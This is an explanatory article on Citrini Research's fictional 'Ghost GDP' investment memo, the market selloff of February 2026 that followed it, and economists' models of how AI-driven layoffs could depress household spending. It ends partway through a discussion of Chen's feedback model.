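# Citrini Research's "Ghost GDP" Scenario and the February 2026 Market Selloff

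## The memo, its authors and the economics needed to read it

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is financial fiction written as an investment memo. Citrini Research, a small New York firm that sells investment ideas to subscribers, published it on Sunday 22 February 2026 and dated it 30 June 2028. The narrator looks back on two years in which AI did everything its backers had hoped for but the American economy collapsed. Companies replaced office workers with AI, profits and output rose, the workers stopped spending, and the damage spread to lenders, house prices and tax receipts. "Ghost GDP" is the memo's name for output that enters the national accounts but does not reach households as income they spend.

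The firm's feed, Citrini (2026), gives the memo's posting time as 19:22 GMT, which was early afternoon in New York and about nineteen hours before the stock exchange opened on Monday. Share prices fell that day, and many commentators blamed the memo for part of the fall. Bloomberg, in *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), suggested that the week's dip may have been the first caused partly by a self-published work of fiction.

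### The authors and their business

James van Geelen founded Citrini Research in 2023. He had earned degrees in biology and psychology at UCLA, then left medical school to start an alternative-healthcare business. A private equity firm bought the business in 2018, and he began investing his own money that year, according to the biography accompanying Hidden Forces' April 2025 podcast interview, *Are We About to Enter the First White-Collar Recession?* He was considering the idea behind the memo by the time of the interview. Lichtenberg (2026) recalled in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* that van Geelen had warned on the podcast of a "sword of Damocles" over white-collar employees.

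His firm sells thematic research. It picks a trend, such as weight-loss drugs or the building of data centres, and works out which shares should rise as a result. In its slogan, it promises subscribers that they will never have to ask "what's the trade?" Garcia reported in *This top stock-picker spotted Nvidia and GLP-1s early* in January 2026 that a basic subscription cost $999, with a separate tier for institutions. Garcia also described Citrini as regularly the number one finance newsletter on Substack, which hosts it, though Bloomberg still called the firm "lesser-known".

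Van Geelen's investment record is a large part of what he sells, but the published figures for it do not match. Garcia and Lichtenberg both reported that his portfolio had risen more than 200% since May 2023. eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* reported that he claimed a 100% return after costs for the firm's model portfolio, which only paying readers can see. In November 2026, Citrini (2026) wrote in *State of the Themes* that this portfolio, the Citrindex, had beaten the S&P 500 index of large American companies by more than 2.5 times since its start.

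Much of that success came from optimism about AI. Spoken Goods' *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario*, a summary of an interview he gave after the memo, lists the companies that supply AI data centres among the firm's good calls. The firm had therefore done well out of the boom when it asked, in the preface, what would happen if its "AI bullishness" kept being right and that turned out to be bad for markets. Van Geelen has since grown warier. 龙 reported in *周期股总在“最便宜”时见顶*, on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, that by October 2026 van Geelen had sold most of his chip shares and held some short positions, which are bets that pay if a share price falls.

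Alap Shah, the co-author, supplied the idea. He founded and directs investments at Lotus Technology Management, a long-short equity fund, which buys some shares and takes short positions in others. According to Hidden Forces' *Why History Can’t Prepare Us for What’s Coming*, he previously worked at the hedge funds Citadel and Viking Global, then at Sentieo, a financial search company that AlphaSense bought for a nine-figure sum. He now also works on LittleBird, a personal AI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as writing software or buying goods, with little supervision). Lotus is small. Blarkad's *Lotus Technology Management, LP* (2026) reproduces a regulatory filing that lists $27 million of holdings at the end of March 2026, down 85% from three months earlier, though such filings leave out short positions.

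eFinancialCareers noted that Shah stands to gain if agents like LittleBird catch on, and so "might be accused of talking his book". It added that most of LittleBird's developers work in India, whose software industry the memo has collapsing.

Van Geelen's firm wrote the memo after the two men had discussed the question. Shah wrote the other two parts of what became a three-part series. The last part sets out his policy proposals, including new taxes on companies.

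### A scenario, not a forecast

The preface includes the disclaimer "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction." A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability, while a scenario describes what could happen under certain assumptions. For example, a bank can test its books against a 40% fall in house prices without predicting one. Citrini Research gives a similar purpose for its scenario, which is to leave readers better prepared for "left tail risks", or unlikely outcomes at the bad end of the range.

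Van Geelen later gave the scenario a probability of 10 to 15% in Odd Lots' *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), a Bloomberg podcast interview of 28 February. A scenario can easily be that unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. Suppose five things must happen in turn, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If June 2028 arrives without a crash, that would not by itself show that van Geelen was wrong, since his estimate implies an 85 to 90% chance of that outcome. The individual steps are easier to test, because many of them have dates.

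He told Odd Lots that he wrote the piece to find one story that would explain two market moves in early 2026. Shares in software and financial-technology companies were falling, while bonds, which tend to gain when investors expect a weaker economy, were rising.

Other people soon treated the scenario as something to forecast. A prediction market on whether it would come true opened on 25 February, three days after publication, and closes on 1 July 2028, according to Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*

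### How far it spread

Counts of the memo's audience vary widely. *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, by Linas, a financial-technology newsletter, put the memo's readership on the social network X at 16 million. The published summary of the Odd Lots interview gives about 30 million views by 28 February. Hidden Forces reports only "more than 4.5 million impressions" for the whole three-part series, without explaining the count. The 30 million figure has the clearest date, but X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, so far fewer people will have read a long essay to the end.

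Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, helped spread the memo by sharing it with the comment "And you think I'm bearish." Linas counted Bloomberg, the Wall Street Journal, Fortune and CNN among the outlets that covered it by the end of the day. On LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI safety, a post under the memo's title, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, recommended it as the view of someone outside the forum's usual debates. Das (2026), in *Meet Alap Shah*, profiled the co-author for India's Business Today on 24 February. Two days later Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, wrote that the memo had "gripped Wall Street" and reported the first big rebuttal from a trading firm. In April Citrini mentioned, half in jest, that its hypothetical scenarios had brought it death threats.

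### The memo's two years

Citrini Research tells the story partly through invented headlines credited to real outlets such as Bloomberg and Reuters, and mixes in true background, so a screenshot of a single passage could easily pass for news. For example, its fictional account of Zendesk's default in 2027 includes the software company's actual sale to two private equity firms in 2022 for $10.2 billion.

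The story begins in late 2025, when AI coding tools become good enough for one competent developer to copy the core of a business software product in weeks. By mid-2026, corporate customers are using that possibility to push down the prices they pay for software. Companies have meanwhile begun to lay off office workers. At first, margins widen, share prices rise, and firms put the profits into more AI. Nominal GDP, or output at current prices, grows at a mid-to-high single-digit annual rate. The S&P 500 peaks near 8,000 in October 2026.

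In the same month of the scenario, ServiceNow's customers cut 15% of their staff and cancel 15% of their software licences, which are sold by the seat. ServiceNow responds by cutting its own workforce and spending the savings on AI. American job openings drop below 5.5 million. Over the next four months, the yield on ten-year government bonds falls from 4.3% to 3.2% as bond investors begin to expect weaker consumer spending.

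In early 2027 AI agents take over much of household shopping. They compare every price and avoid every fee they can, which hurts businesses that earn fees as middlemen between buyers and sellers. These include card networks, and poor results from Mastercard on 29 April 2027 convince investors that the threat is general. By now many laid-off professionals have moved into lower-paid service jobs, pushing down wages there, and those still in office work are saving in case they lose their jobs too. By the second quarter of 2027 the United States is in recession, after two consecutive quarters of falling real GDP (output adjusted for inflation). New claims for unemployment benefit reach 487,000 in the third quarter.

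The crisis then spreads to finance. Software companies had borrowed heavily through private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and insurers rather than banks or public bond markets. These companies begin to default in the third quarter of 2027, and the largest default is Zendesk's, in September. Life insurers hold much of the debt. State regulators tighten the rules on it, and markets crash in November 2027. In India, software exporters lose contracts, the rupee drops 18% in four months, and by early 2028 the government is in preliminary talks with the International Monetary Fund.

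On 30 June 2028, the memo's date, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak, to about 5,000. House prices in San Francisco have fallen 11% in a year. Federal tax receipts for the first quarter were 12% below official projections, and politicians are arguing over two rescue plans. A full mortgage crisis has not yet begun. If one does, the narrator expects the total fall in share prices to match the 57% drop after 2007.

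The same loop repeats throughout the sequence. AI improves, companies need fewer workers, the workers spend less, and firms with weaker sales buy more AI to protect their margins. Citrini Research calls this the "human intelligence displacement spiral" and a "negative feedback loop with no natural brake". A plainer name is the layoff spiral. "Negative" here means harmful, although an engineer would call a loop that feeds on itself positive feedback.

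In the last lines, the narrator returns to February 2026. Share prices are near record highs, the feedback loops have not begun, and the firm is "certain some of these scenarios won't materialize".

### Output, income and spending

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and statisticians can count it in two ways. One is to add up spending on finished goods and services:

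GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

Here C is household spending, I is investment by firms in things like buildings and equipment, G is government purchases, and X − M is exports minus imports. The other way to measure GDP is to add up the income that production generates, mainly wages and profits. Apart from measurement errors, the two totals are equal, because every dollar a buyer pays is a dollar somebody receives. A bakery that sells $100 of bread and buys no ingredients adds $100 to the spending count. If it pays its staff $60 and the owner keeps $40, it also adds $100 to the income count. If an automatic oven then replaces half the staff, wages fall to $30, profit rises to $70, and GDP stays the same. Ghost GDP is a claim about who receives the income from production and whether they spend it.

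The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. In the bakery it falls from 60% to 30%. For the United States, Citrini Research gives 64% in 1974 and 56% in 2024, then imagines a fall to 46% by 2028. In an economy with $1,000 of annual output, that 10-point fall would move $100 a year from workers to owners.

How much household spending changes as a result depends on the propensity to consume, the part of an extra dollar that its recipient spends. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each dollar gained or lost and owners spend 40 cents (both figures are made up for the arithmetic). Workers then cut their spending by $90, owners raise theirs by $40, and household spending falls by $50:

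change in C = $100 × (0.4 − 0.9) = −$50

Output can hold up if companies spend the missing $50 on data centres, since that spending counts as investment (I). If nobody spends it, firms have made $50 of goods they cannot sell, and they will probably make fewer next year.

High earners usually have a lower propensity to consume than low earners, yet they account for far more of total spending. Citrini Research attributes more than half of American consumer spending to the top 10% of earners. A product manager in the memo goes from earning $180,000 a year to earning $45,000 as an Uber driver. Even if she spends only 60 cents of each dollar, her spending falls by $81,000. A worker who earns $40,000, spends all of it and then loses the whole income cuts spending by $40,000, less than half as much. The product manager also has savings, which in the memo delay the cut by two or three quarters.

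The velocity of money is the number of times a year that the average dollar is spent on newly produced goods and services. It equals nominal GDP divided by the quantity of money. A town with $100 in cash and $500 of sales a year has a velocity of 5. If residents grow nervous and hold their cash longer, velocity might drop to 4, and the same $100 would then support only $400 of sales. In the memo, velocity "flatlined" because a cluster of AI chips in North Dakota now does the work of 10,000 people in Manhattan without buying consumer goods. With velocity flat, total spending can grow only as fast as the quantity of money.

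## Can output rise while household spending falls?

Citrini Research describes ghost GDP as output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy". Taken literally, this is almost impossible, because whatever a buyer pays becomes somebody's income. Unsold goods are the main exception. If a carmaker builds 1,000 cars that nobody buys, statisticians count them as investment in inventories, as though the company had bought them from itself. But the carmaker will soon build fewer cars, and much of what AI produces in the memo, such as answers to customers' questions, cannot be stored.

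The idea makes more sense in a looser version, where output grows but the income from it goes to people and companies that spend little of it on consumer goods. Household spending can then fall while GDP rises, as long as somebody else buys more.

### Who would buy the output

GDP can rise while consumption falls only if investment, government purchases and net exports together rise by more than consumption falls. Suppose GDP is $30 trillion, roughly the size of the American economy, and households buy 70% of it, the share given in the memo. Households then spend $21 trillion, and the other three components total $9 trillion. If households cut their spending by 3%, or $630 billion, and GDP still grows by 3%, or $900 billion, the other components must grow by $1.53 trillion, or 17%, in a single year.

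Data-centre spending is the obvious candidate to offset a fall in household spending. In the memo, the largest cloud companies are still spending $150-200 billion on data centres every quarter as the economy weakens, or $600-800 billion a year. That would offset about half of the $1.53 trillion if it were all new spending, but much of it is not. Spending $700 billion in each of two years adds nothing to GDP growth in the second. Part of the money also goes abroad. When an American company buys chips from Taiwan, investment and imports rise by the same amount and American GDP stays the same. Citrini Research lists Taiwan and South Korea among the scenario's winners. Before allowing for imports, data-centre spending would have to grow by $210 billion in a year to offset a 1% fall in household spending.

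Other companies' spending on AI does less to offset the fall in household spending, because in the memo it is mostly a running cost that replaces wages. One company cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI spending from $5 million to $20 million. GDP does not count the $20 million separately, because it is already part of the price of what the company sells. Workers lose $30 million, AI suppliers gain $15 million, and the company keeps the other $15 million unless competition makes it cut its prices.

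Two other things would limit the damage to output. Households that cut back also buy fewer imports, and rising share prices encourage shareholders to spend. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, judged in a briefing on AI that stock-market wealth had so far supported American demand more than AI capital spending had. He also thought stock-market wealth was the more fragile of the two over the next couple of years.

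### Growth first, then recession

In Citrini Research's scenario, output rises for only part of the two years. In the first phase, which runs through 2026, output per hour rises faster than at any time since the 1950s, but real wages fall for most of the year. In the second phase, real GDP falls, starting no later than the first quarter of 2027.

Only the first phase, the boom, is ghost GDP in the memo's sense. The second is an ordinary recession, in which households spend less, nobody else makes up the difference, and the national accounts record the fall. Critics and the memo's narrator both blur the two phases. *A viral research note on AI gets its economics wrong* (2026), which calls the memo's economics "shaky", discusses a future in which "output keeps growing", but that describes only the boom. The narrator says in June 2028 that "the output is still there", more than a year after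 real GDP started to fall.

It is also unclear how far household spending falls during the first phase. Laid-off professionals are still living on their savings, and share prices are at record highs. By February 2027 people who still have jobs are saving more, and the narrator says only that spending "softened". The economist Noah Smith (2026) complained in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* that without an explicit model of the economy, readers could not see which assumptions produced the crash.

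### A formal definition

Xupeng Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, supplied a model less than three weeks after the memo. Chen, an engineer at New York University, describes it as a stress test and not a forecast. He defines ghost GDP as the gap between two growth rates:

ghost GDP = growth of output − growth of labour income

If output grows by 5% and total wages by 1%, ghost GDP is 4 percentage points. The labour share is wages divided by output, so this gap is roughly the percentage rate at which the share shrinks. The memo's 10-point fall in the labour share over four years implies ghost GDP of about 5 percentage points a year, compared with about 0.3 points a year for the slower decline it gives for the previous half-century.

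By this definition, the United States has averaged positive ghost GDP over the past fifty years, and household spending grew in most of those years. A positive number therefore does not mean there is a crisis, though 5 points a year would be far above past levels. The number can also stay positive during a recession. If output falls by 2% and wages fall by 6%, ghost GDP is again 4 points. Chen's definition covers both phases the memo describes, while Citrini Research's own wording fits only the first.

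Chen also charts the gap between real GDP growth and real personal income growth as a proxy for ghost GDP, and finds that the gap has widened since 2020. Personal income includes dividends, interest and government benefits as well as wages, so the chart does not measure ghost GDP as he defines it.

### How much growth would make up for lower wages

To get from wages to spending, Chen uses an equation for household consumption:

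C = c × s × Y + (1 − c) × (1 − s) × Y

Y is output, s is the labour share, and c is the propensity to consume out of wages. The first term is what households spend from wages, and the second is what they spend from profits.

If c is 0.8, households spend 80 cents of each dollar of wages and 20 cents of each dollar of profit. With output of 100 and a labour share of 60%, they spend 48 from wages and 8 from profits, or 56 in total. If the labour share drops to 50%, they spend 40 and 10, or 50 in total. Investment, government purchases and net exports must then rise from 44 to 50 to keep output at 100. Household spending would return to 56 if output grew by 12%, with the 112 split evenly between wages and profits.

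The result depends heavily on what owners do with their profits. Chen's equation forces the two propensities to add up to 1, which keeps the algebra short but has no evidence behind it. The research he cites supports only the weaker claim that people spend more of their wages than of their capital income. If owners spend 50 cents of each dollar of profit, the drop is half as large:

| Spent from each dollar of profit | Household spending at a 60% labour share | Household spending at a 50% labour share | Output growth needed to make up the loss |
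|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 56 | 50 | 12% |
| 50 cents | 68 | 65 | about 5% |

The same arithmetic applies to the memo's own labour shares of 56% and 46%. At 20 cents, output would have to grow by 12.6% over the four years, or about 3% a year, to keep household spending level. At 50 cents, a little over 1% a year would be enough. Nominal growth of 6% with inflation of 2-3% would be sufficient in both cases. Household spending would therefore probably stagnate or grow slowly during the memo's boom, even at 20 cents. It would fall once output stopped growing, so the memo's crash needs a separate explanation for why growth stops.

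Chen also links wages to economic trouble through the velocity of money. He assumes that velocity moves in proportion to household consumption per dollar of output, so the drop from 56 to 50 lowers it by about 11%. But velocity as usually defined also includes investment spending, such as the money owners put into a new data centre. Chen points out that American velocity fell by 36% between 1997 and 2025, from 2.19 to 1.41, and considers this consistent with his model. But under his equation, with propensities of 0.8 and 0.2, the entire fifty-year decline in the labour share lowers velocity by only about 8%. The large amounts of money the Federal Reserve created after 2008 and during the pandemic more likely caused most of the rest.

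### Profits are also income

Many economists rejected the memo's premise outright. *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'* (Cingari, 2026) summarised the Wall Street response as a reminder that past productivity booms fuelled growth. In *Good Things Are Good*, Josh Barro (2026) wrote that he worries about many things in the economy, but not that "productivity growth will get too high".

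This confidence comes from the idea that owners either spend their profits or save them, and that their savings become available to borrowers. If owners save more than firms want to borrow, interest rates fall until more projects are worth financing. For example, a firm might build a factory with a 3% loan that it would not have built with a 6% one. Household spending becomes a smaller share of output and investment a larger share, but total output does not have to fall.

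In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas tried to find out when this would fail. He starts with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and no more. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200.

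His numerical version has workers spending 90% of their income and owners 20%. Households also buy a baseline amount whatever they earn, initially 38 out of an output of 100. With a labour share of 60%, the average propensity to consume is 0.62, and output settles at the baseline divided by what remains:

38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100

AI then cuts the labour share to 5% and lowers prices by 30%. Because people already have most of what they want, cheaper goods raise the baseline only to 40. The average propensity falls to 0.235, and output falls to 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52.

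Imas concludes that AI will "probably not" shrink the economy, partly because the labour share would have to collapse for this to happen. But if the labour share fell to 50%, a fall about as large as the one in the memo, his own formula gives an 11% drop in output, to 89. Cheaper goods would have to raise the baseline from 38 to 45 to prevent that drop. His better reasons for doubting that the economy would shrink are outside the formula, which omits investment.

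When he adds investment, the outcome depends on how far interest rates can fall. Keeping output at 100 after the labour share collapses to 5% would require investment to rise from 15% of output to more than 50%. If rates hit a floor before then, output drops to about 37. The case is extreme, but it shows the weak point in the argument about profits, which is that cheap loans do not help much if firms expect too few customers for what they would build.

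Imas also doubts that rich people ever run out of things to buy, since earlier generations did not imagine air conditioning or video games. Tyler Cowen made a similar argument in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026). He wrote that falling prices might tempt people to hold on to their money, but that the new goods would be attractive enough for them to spend it. This is a good reply to the island story for the owners, but it doesn't address workers with no income, who may want the new goods just as much but can't buy them.

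Lichtenberg reported that defenders of the memo compare its scenario to the "Engels' pause", the decades in early industrial Britain when output per worker rose but real wages barely moved. Even Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026), a critical reply, treated distribution as the memo's strongest point. The example supports weak wages during a boom, but not the crash. Britain's economy kept growing through the pause, and industrialists put much of their profit into new machinery.

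### Cheaper goods and real incomes

A household can buy more with the same pay if prices fall. Michael Bloch's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM* (2026) builds an optimistic counter-scenario on this point, copying the memo's format and many of its invented headlines. In his version, unemployment peaks at 5.8% and falls to 3.1% by June 2028. The median household's purchasing power has risen 18% since 2025, almost entirely because AI has made services such as tax preparation, insurance and legal advice cheaper. A standard of living that cost $100,000 in 2025 costs $85,000 in 2027.

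Bloch's figures are as fictional as Citrini Research's, but he is right that the memo hardly mentions the money customers would save. It describes a collapse in estate agents' commissions, delivery charges and card fees, then follows the damage to the companies that collected them. In one of Bloch's examples, a commission cut of 2 percentage points saves the buyer of a $420,000 home $8,400. That is substantial for buyers, but over 5 million sales a year it totals $42 billion, only about 0.2% of the $21 trillion of household spending used earlier.

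He also distinguishes between two kinds of falling prices. When prices fall because people are buying less, firms lose revenue and lay off staff. When they fall because production has become cheaper, as with televisions and computers, people can buy more and firms can still make money.

Chen accepts that this could weaken his mechanism, "particularly if product market competition is vigorous". He gives three reasons it might not protect households: firms might keep the savings as profit; families might spend most of their money on things that AI does not make much cheaper, such as housing, healthcare and education; and household debts are fixed in dollars. A family that earns $100,000 and pays $30,000 on its mortgage has $70,000 left to spend. If its income falls by 10%, it has $60,000 left, and other prices must fall by 14% for it to buy as much as before. For the memo's product manager,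 whose pay falls by 75%, prices would have to fall much further than Bloch imagines.

Prices in 2026 showed little sign of the general fall that his scenario requires. PIMCO, a large bond investment firm, reported upward pressure on the Federal Reserve's preferred measure of inflation, when energy prices had also jumped. Investors expected the Fed to raise interest rates in 2027. PIMCO also thought that owners of capital and some skilled workers might receive most of the gains from AI.

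### What central banks and governments could do

Smith writes in his subtitle that if AI does crash the economy, "we know how to deal with it". A central bank can cut interest rates, and a government can cut taxes or send people money. The most detailed test of this claim is *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), which runs the same automation shock through a model economy with and without a policy response.

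Workers in the model spend everything they earn. Owners, the richest 10% of people, save much of their income because they value wealth for its own sake. Output starts at 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. AI then raises the owners' share to 43%.

First suppose that the central bank holds the real (after-inflation) interest rate constant. Owners' consumption and investment still total 40, because the larger profit share raises them as much as weaker sales lower them. Workers spend all their wages, so output must settle where the remaining 43% equals 40, which is at about 93. The 3-point shift in income has therefore cut output by 7%, even though the economy could have produced 110 at full employment. Workers' income falls by about 12%, while owners' income does not change. Each firm automates to cut its own costs and does not consider that its former workers were other firms'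 customers.

If the central bank instead maintains full employment, output rises. Firms at first invest heavily to use the new technology, and household consumption falls, especially among workers. As the capital stock grows, workers' consumption recovers and eventually exceeds its starting level. Output can therefore rise while household spending falls, at least temporarily, because investment makes up the difference, much as in the memo's first phase. In the model, the same shock can produce a boom or a slump depending on policy, which contradicts Barro's confidence that a productivity boom cannot do this kind of damage.

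Fornaro and Wolf find two problems with relying on the central bank, though they do not predict a slump. Automation reduces firms' demand for labour, so real wages must fall at first to keep everyone employed. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so real wages fall through higher prices, and the central bank has to tolerate some inflation. Later, weak spending by workers pushes down the interest rate that full employment requires. If that rate falls below zero, the central bank cannot reach it, because savers can hold cash instead.

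Citrini Research's narrator dismisses rate cuts for a different reason, arguing that even a zero rate would not change the fact that AI can do a $180,000 product manager's work for $200 a month. This is true of the product manager's old job, but cheaper borrowing could still create demand for other work, as long as there is some that AI does not do more cheaply. Rates also have room to fall for much of the scenario, since ten-year government bonds still yield 3.2% after bond investors have begun to expect weaker spending.

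Governments can transfer income directly, and the consumption equation gives a rough estimate of how much is needed. With propensities of 0.8 and 0.2, each $100 moved from owners to workers raises household spending by $60. Transfers worth 10% of output would reverse the drop from 56 to 50, and transfers of 5% would reverse half of it. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) argues that even transfers of 5% of GDP would not require a tax increase of that size. Federal payroll taxes already take about 6% of GDP from labour, and the government could replace them with a broad consumption tax that owners of capital would also pay. Fornaro and Wolf also favour cutting labour taxes or subsidising employment, because these measures make workers cheaper to hire and so reduce inflation while supporting incomes. A payroll tax cut gives nothing to people who have already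 lost their jobs, so the Marginal Revolution proposal includes some direct payments to people without wages.

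## The layoff spiral and what might stop it

The slump in the memo begins with a decision that makes sense for an individual company. In Citrini Research's example, a company replaces some staff with AI and cuts its yearly costs from $105 million to $90 million, but the employees it lays off were other companies' customers. Whether this becomes a spiral depends on how large each round of layoffs is compared with the one before.

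### One turn of the loop

The company's payroll falls by $30 million, from $100 million to $70 million. The company pays half of the savings to AI suppliers and keeps the other half as profit. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that workers spend 80 cents of each dollar and owners spend 20 cents. If the laid-off workers find no other income, they spend $24 million less.

The AI suppliers pay part of their $15 million to chip makers, power companies and their own engineers. The company can pay out its $15 million as dividends, buy more AI or leave it in the bank. For simplicity, suppose all $30 million ends up with owners, who spend $6 million of it. Household spending then falls by $18 million. If the extra savings fund $18 million of new investment, total sales do not fall and the loop ends.

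If they do not, other companies lose $18 million of sales. A company would normally cut its payroll roughly in line with its sales. One that responds by buying AI cuts payroll further, which moves more income from workers to owners. The table shows the result of three such responses, assuming no new investment, no government help and no new jobs:

| Payroll cut for each dollar of lost sales | Further sales lost for each dollar | Total sales lost |
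|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | $0.56 | $41 million |
| $1.00 | $0.80 | $90 million |
| $1.33 | $1.00 | No limit |

In the middle row, each dollar of lost sales costs workers a dollar of pay and owners nothing, so households spend 80 cents less. The second round of losses is 80% as large as the first and the third is 64% as large, so the losses gradually fade. They continue without end only if companies cut payroll by at least $1.33 for every dollar of sales they lose. A frightened software company might do that, but a large part of the economy would have to do it at once. Citrini Research describes a loop with "no natural brake" but doesn't estimate how much companies would cut payroll in response to lost sales.

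Even such a loop would eventually end, because companies would run out of staff to lay off. At $30 million a round, the company in the example would run out of payroll to cut in the fourth round.

The memo's loop also combines two causes of layoffs, weak sales and improving AI. Improving AI would lead to new layoffs each year even if no company had lost a customer. The narrator connects the two by claiming that every dollar saved on staff went into better AI, but in the memo's example only half of the savings go to AI suppliers.

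### Why weak sales might not slow AI buying

Many recessions correct their own cause. In the narrator's example of overbuilding, construction slows, interest rates fall, and cheaper loans start construction again. Companies also tend to postpone buying equipment when sales are weak, so one might expect a slump to slow the spread of AI.

Citrini Research argues that most companies buy AI as an operating expense that replaces a larger one, which the memo calls "OpEx substitution". A company short of money therefore has more reason to buy AI. In the memo's scenario, software companies' share prices have fallen 40-60%, and these companies adopt AI fastest because they cannot risk waiting. Kodak and Blockbuster, by contrast, resisted new technology and declined slowly.

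AI spending can rise during a slump as long as there is plenty left to automate. Suppose AI answers 300 of a call centre's 1,000 daily calls. If weak sales reduce the calls to 800 and the company raises AI's share to half, AI answers 400 calls and the company buys more of it. Once AI answers every call it can handle, a further drop in calls reduces the company's AI spending. AI suppliers face another risk because they build data centres well before earning revenue from them, and their lenders must expect enough customers to use the capacity.

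### Why companies that see the danger keep automating

Managers who expect layoffs to destroy their own companies' sales have a reason to hold back. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) cite the memo and ask why far-sighted companies would not stop the spiral. They answer that a company keeps all the savings from its layoffs but bears only part of the resulting loss in sales.

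The paper's model has several identical companies in one industry, each deciding how many of its tasks to give to AI. With the paper's illustrative values, AI that costs $30,000 a year can replace a worker who costs $100,000, saving the company $70,000. The worker recovers 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the $70,000 not recovered on the industry's products, so each layoff costs the industry $35,000 in sales. If there are seven companies, the one that made the layoff loses $5,000 of those sales and its six rivals lose the other $30,000.

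Each further task is harder to hand over to AI than the last. A company acting alone keeps automating until the extra cost of integration reaches $65,000 per task, which is its $70,000 saving minus its own $5,000 of lost sales. If the seven companies could act together, they would count the full $35,000 and stop when the cost reached $35,000. With the integration costs in the paper's charts, they automate 65% of tasks when 35% would give them the highest combined profit. The general formula for the gap is:

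excess automation = ℓ × (1 − 1/N) ÷ k

Here ℓ is the sales lost per automated task, N is the number of companies, and k measures how quickly integration costs rise. With pay set at 1, the example has ℓ = 0.35, N = 7 and k = 1, which gives an excess of 0.30, or 30% of tasks. A monopolist bears all the lost sales, so it has no excess.

This hurts owners as well as workers. At 35% automation, profit rises by $6,125 per original job, but at 65% it rises by only $1,625. In an industry with very many companies, the gain disappears.

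Foresight does not help, because a company's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do. Other forces that might slow automation are also weak. If owners spent 20 cents of each dollar of profit on the industry's products, automation would fall from 65% to about 64%. Lower wages would reduce the saving from each layoff, but rivals would still bear most of the lost sales. The result reverses only if displaced workers move into better-paid jobs. Automation then increases sales, but each company receives only part of the gain, so companies automate too little.

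This supports the memo's claim that sensible decisions by individual companies can add up to a bad outcome, but the model does not produce a spiral. Weak sales never cause further automation, and output does not fall, because prices drop until everything is sold. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that the problem would be worse in an economy with many industries, since layoffs in one would reduce sales in all of them. But some of the money that leaves the model's single industry, including the $30,000 paid for AI, would be income for people elsewhere. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the result a vulnerability because layoffs had not reached the scale or speed at which it would show up in profits.

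### A race between layoffs and new work

Chen's model includes a feedback loop in which weak sales lead to further automation. It also includes what economists call reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for people as machines take over old ones. Some of these tasks come from AI itself, such as checking its output, and others come from services that were too expensive to offer before.

Companies in the model adopt AI along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a ceiling:

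adoption = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−speed × (t − t₀)))

The midpoint of the curve is t₀. Chen sets the ceiling at 80% of the tasks AI can do, and the speed at 2, with time measured in years. One year before the midpoint, companies have automated about 10% of those tasks. This rises to about 40% at the midpoint and 70% one year after it, so most of the change happens within two years, even in his mildest scenario.

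The labour share then changes each year according to three forces:

change in labour share = new-task creation − direct displacement − 0.3 × demand shortfall

Direct displacement is the work that AI takes over because it has improved. The demand shortfall, which represents the layoff spiral, is the percentage by which sales fall below what companies expected.

Chen derives three possible outcomes. If new tasks appear faster than AI removes old ones, the labour share holds steady or rises. If AI removes tasks faster than new ones appear but improves more slowly than a critical rate, the labour share falls to a lower level and stays there. If AI improves faster than that, the labour share falls to zero unless the government intervenes.

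His simulations assume that AI capability grows by 5%, 20% or 40% a year. At 5%, the labour share falls slowly, much as it has in the past. At 20%, household consumption falls by 5-12% over ten years, compared with 5% in the 2007-09 recession, and at 40% it falls by 15-30%. Tripling the rate of new-task creation makes the 20% scenario much milder. He also ran the model 2,000 times with randomly drawn assumptions. In the median run, new work absorbed the displaced workers, but in about 14% of runs demand fell short by more than 30%.

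That 14% falls within van Geelen's own estimate of 10-15% for the memo's scenario, but it does not confirm that estimate. The share of runs that end badly depends on the range of assumptions Chen drew from, and nobody knows how likely those assumptions are.

Chen compares his results with those of Daron Acemoglu, an economist who estimated that AI would add only about 0.7-1.6% to GDP over a decade. Chen attributes the difference to three features of his model: feedback from weak sales, fast improvement and adoption of AI, and the large share of spending that comes from high earners. Without these features, his results match Acemoglu's.

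### Problems with the feedback

The feedback in this model requires companies to overestimate their sales. If they expect sales of 100 and get 94, the 6% shortfall takes a further 1.8 percentage points off the labour share that year. If they then expect 94 and get 94, the feedback disappears, even though sales are still 6% lower. A lasting spiral therefore requires companies to overestimate sales year after year. Real managers might well cut staff in response to a fall they had foreseen, so this is a weakness in Chen's equation more than in the memo's scenario.

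The condition that separates a stable decline from an explosive one also has a mistake in it. The paper gives the growth rate of any departure from the balance point as:

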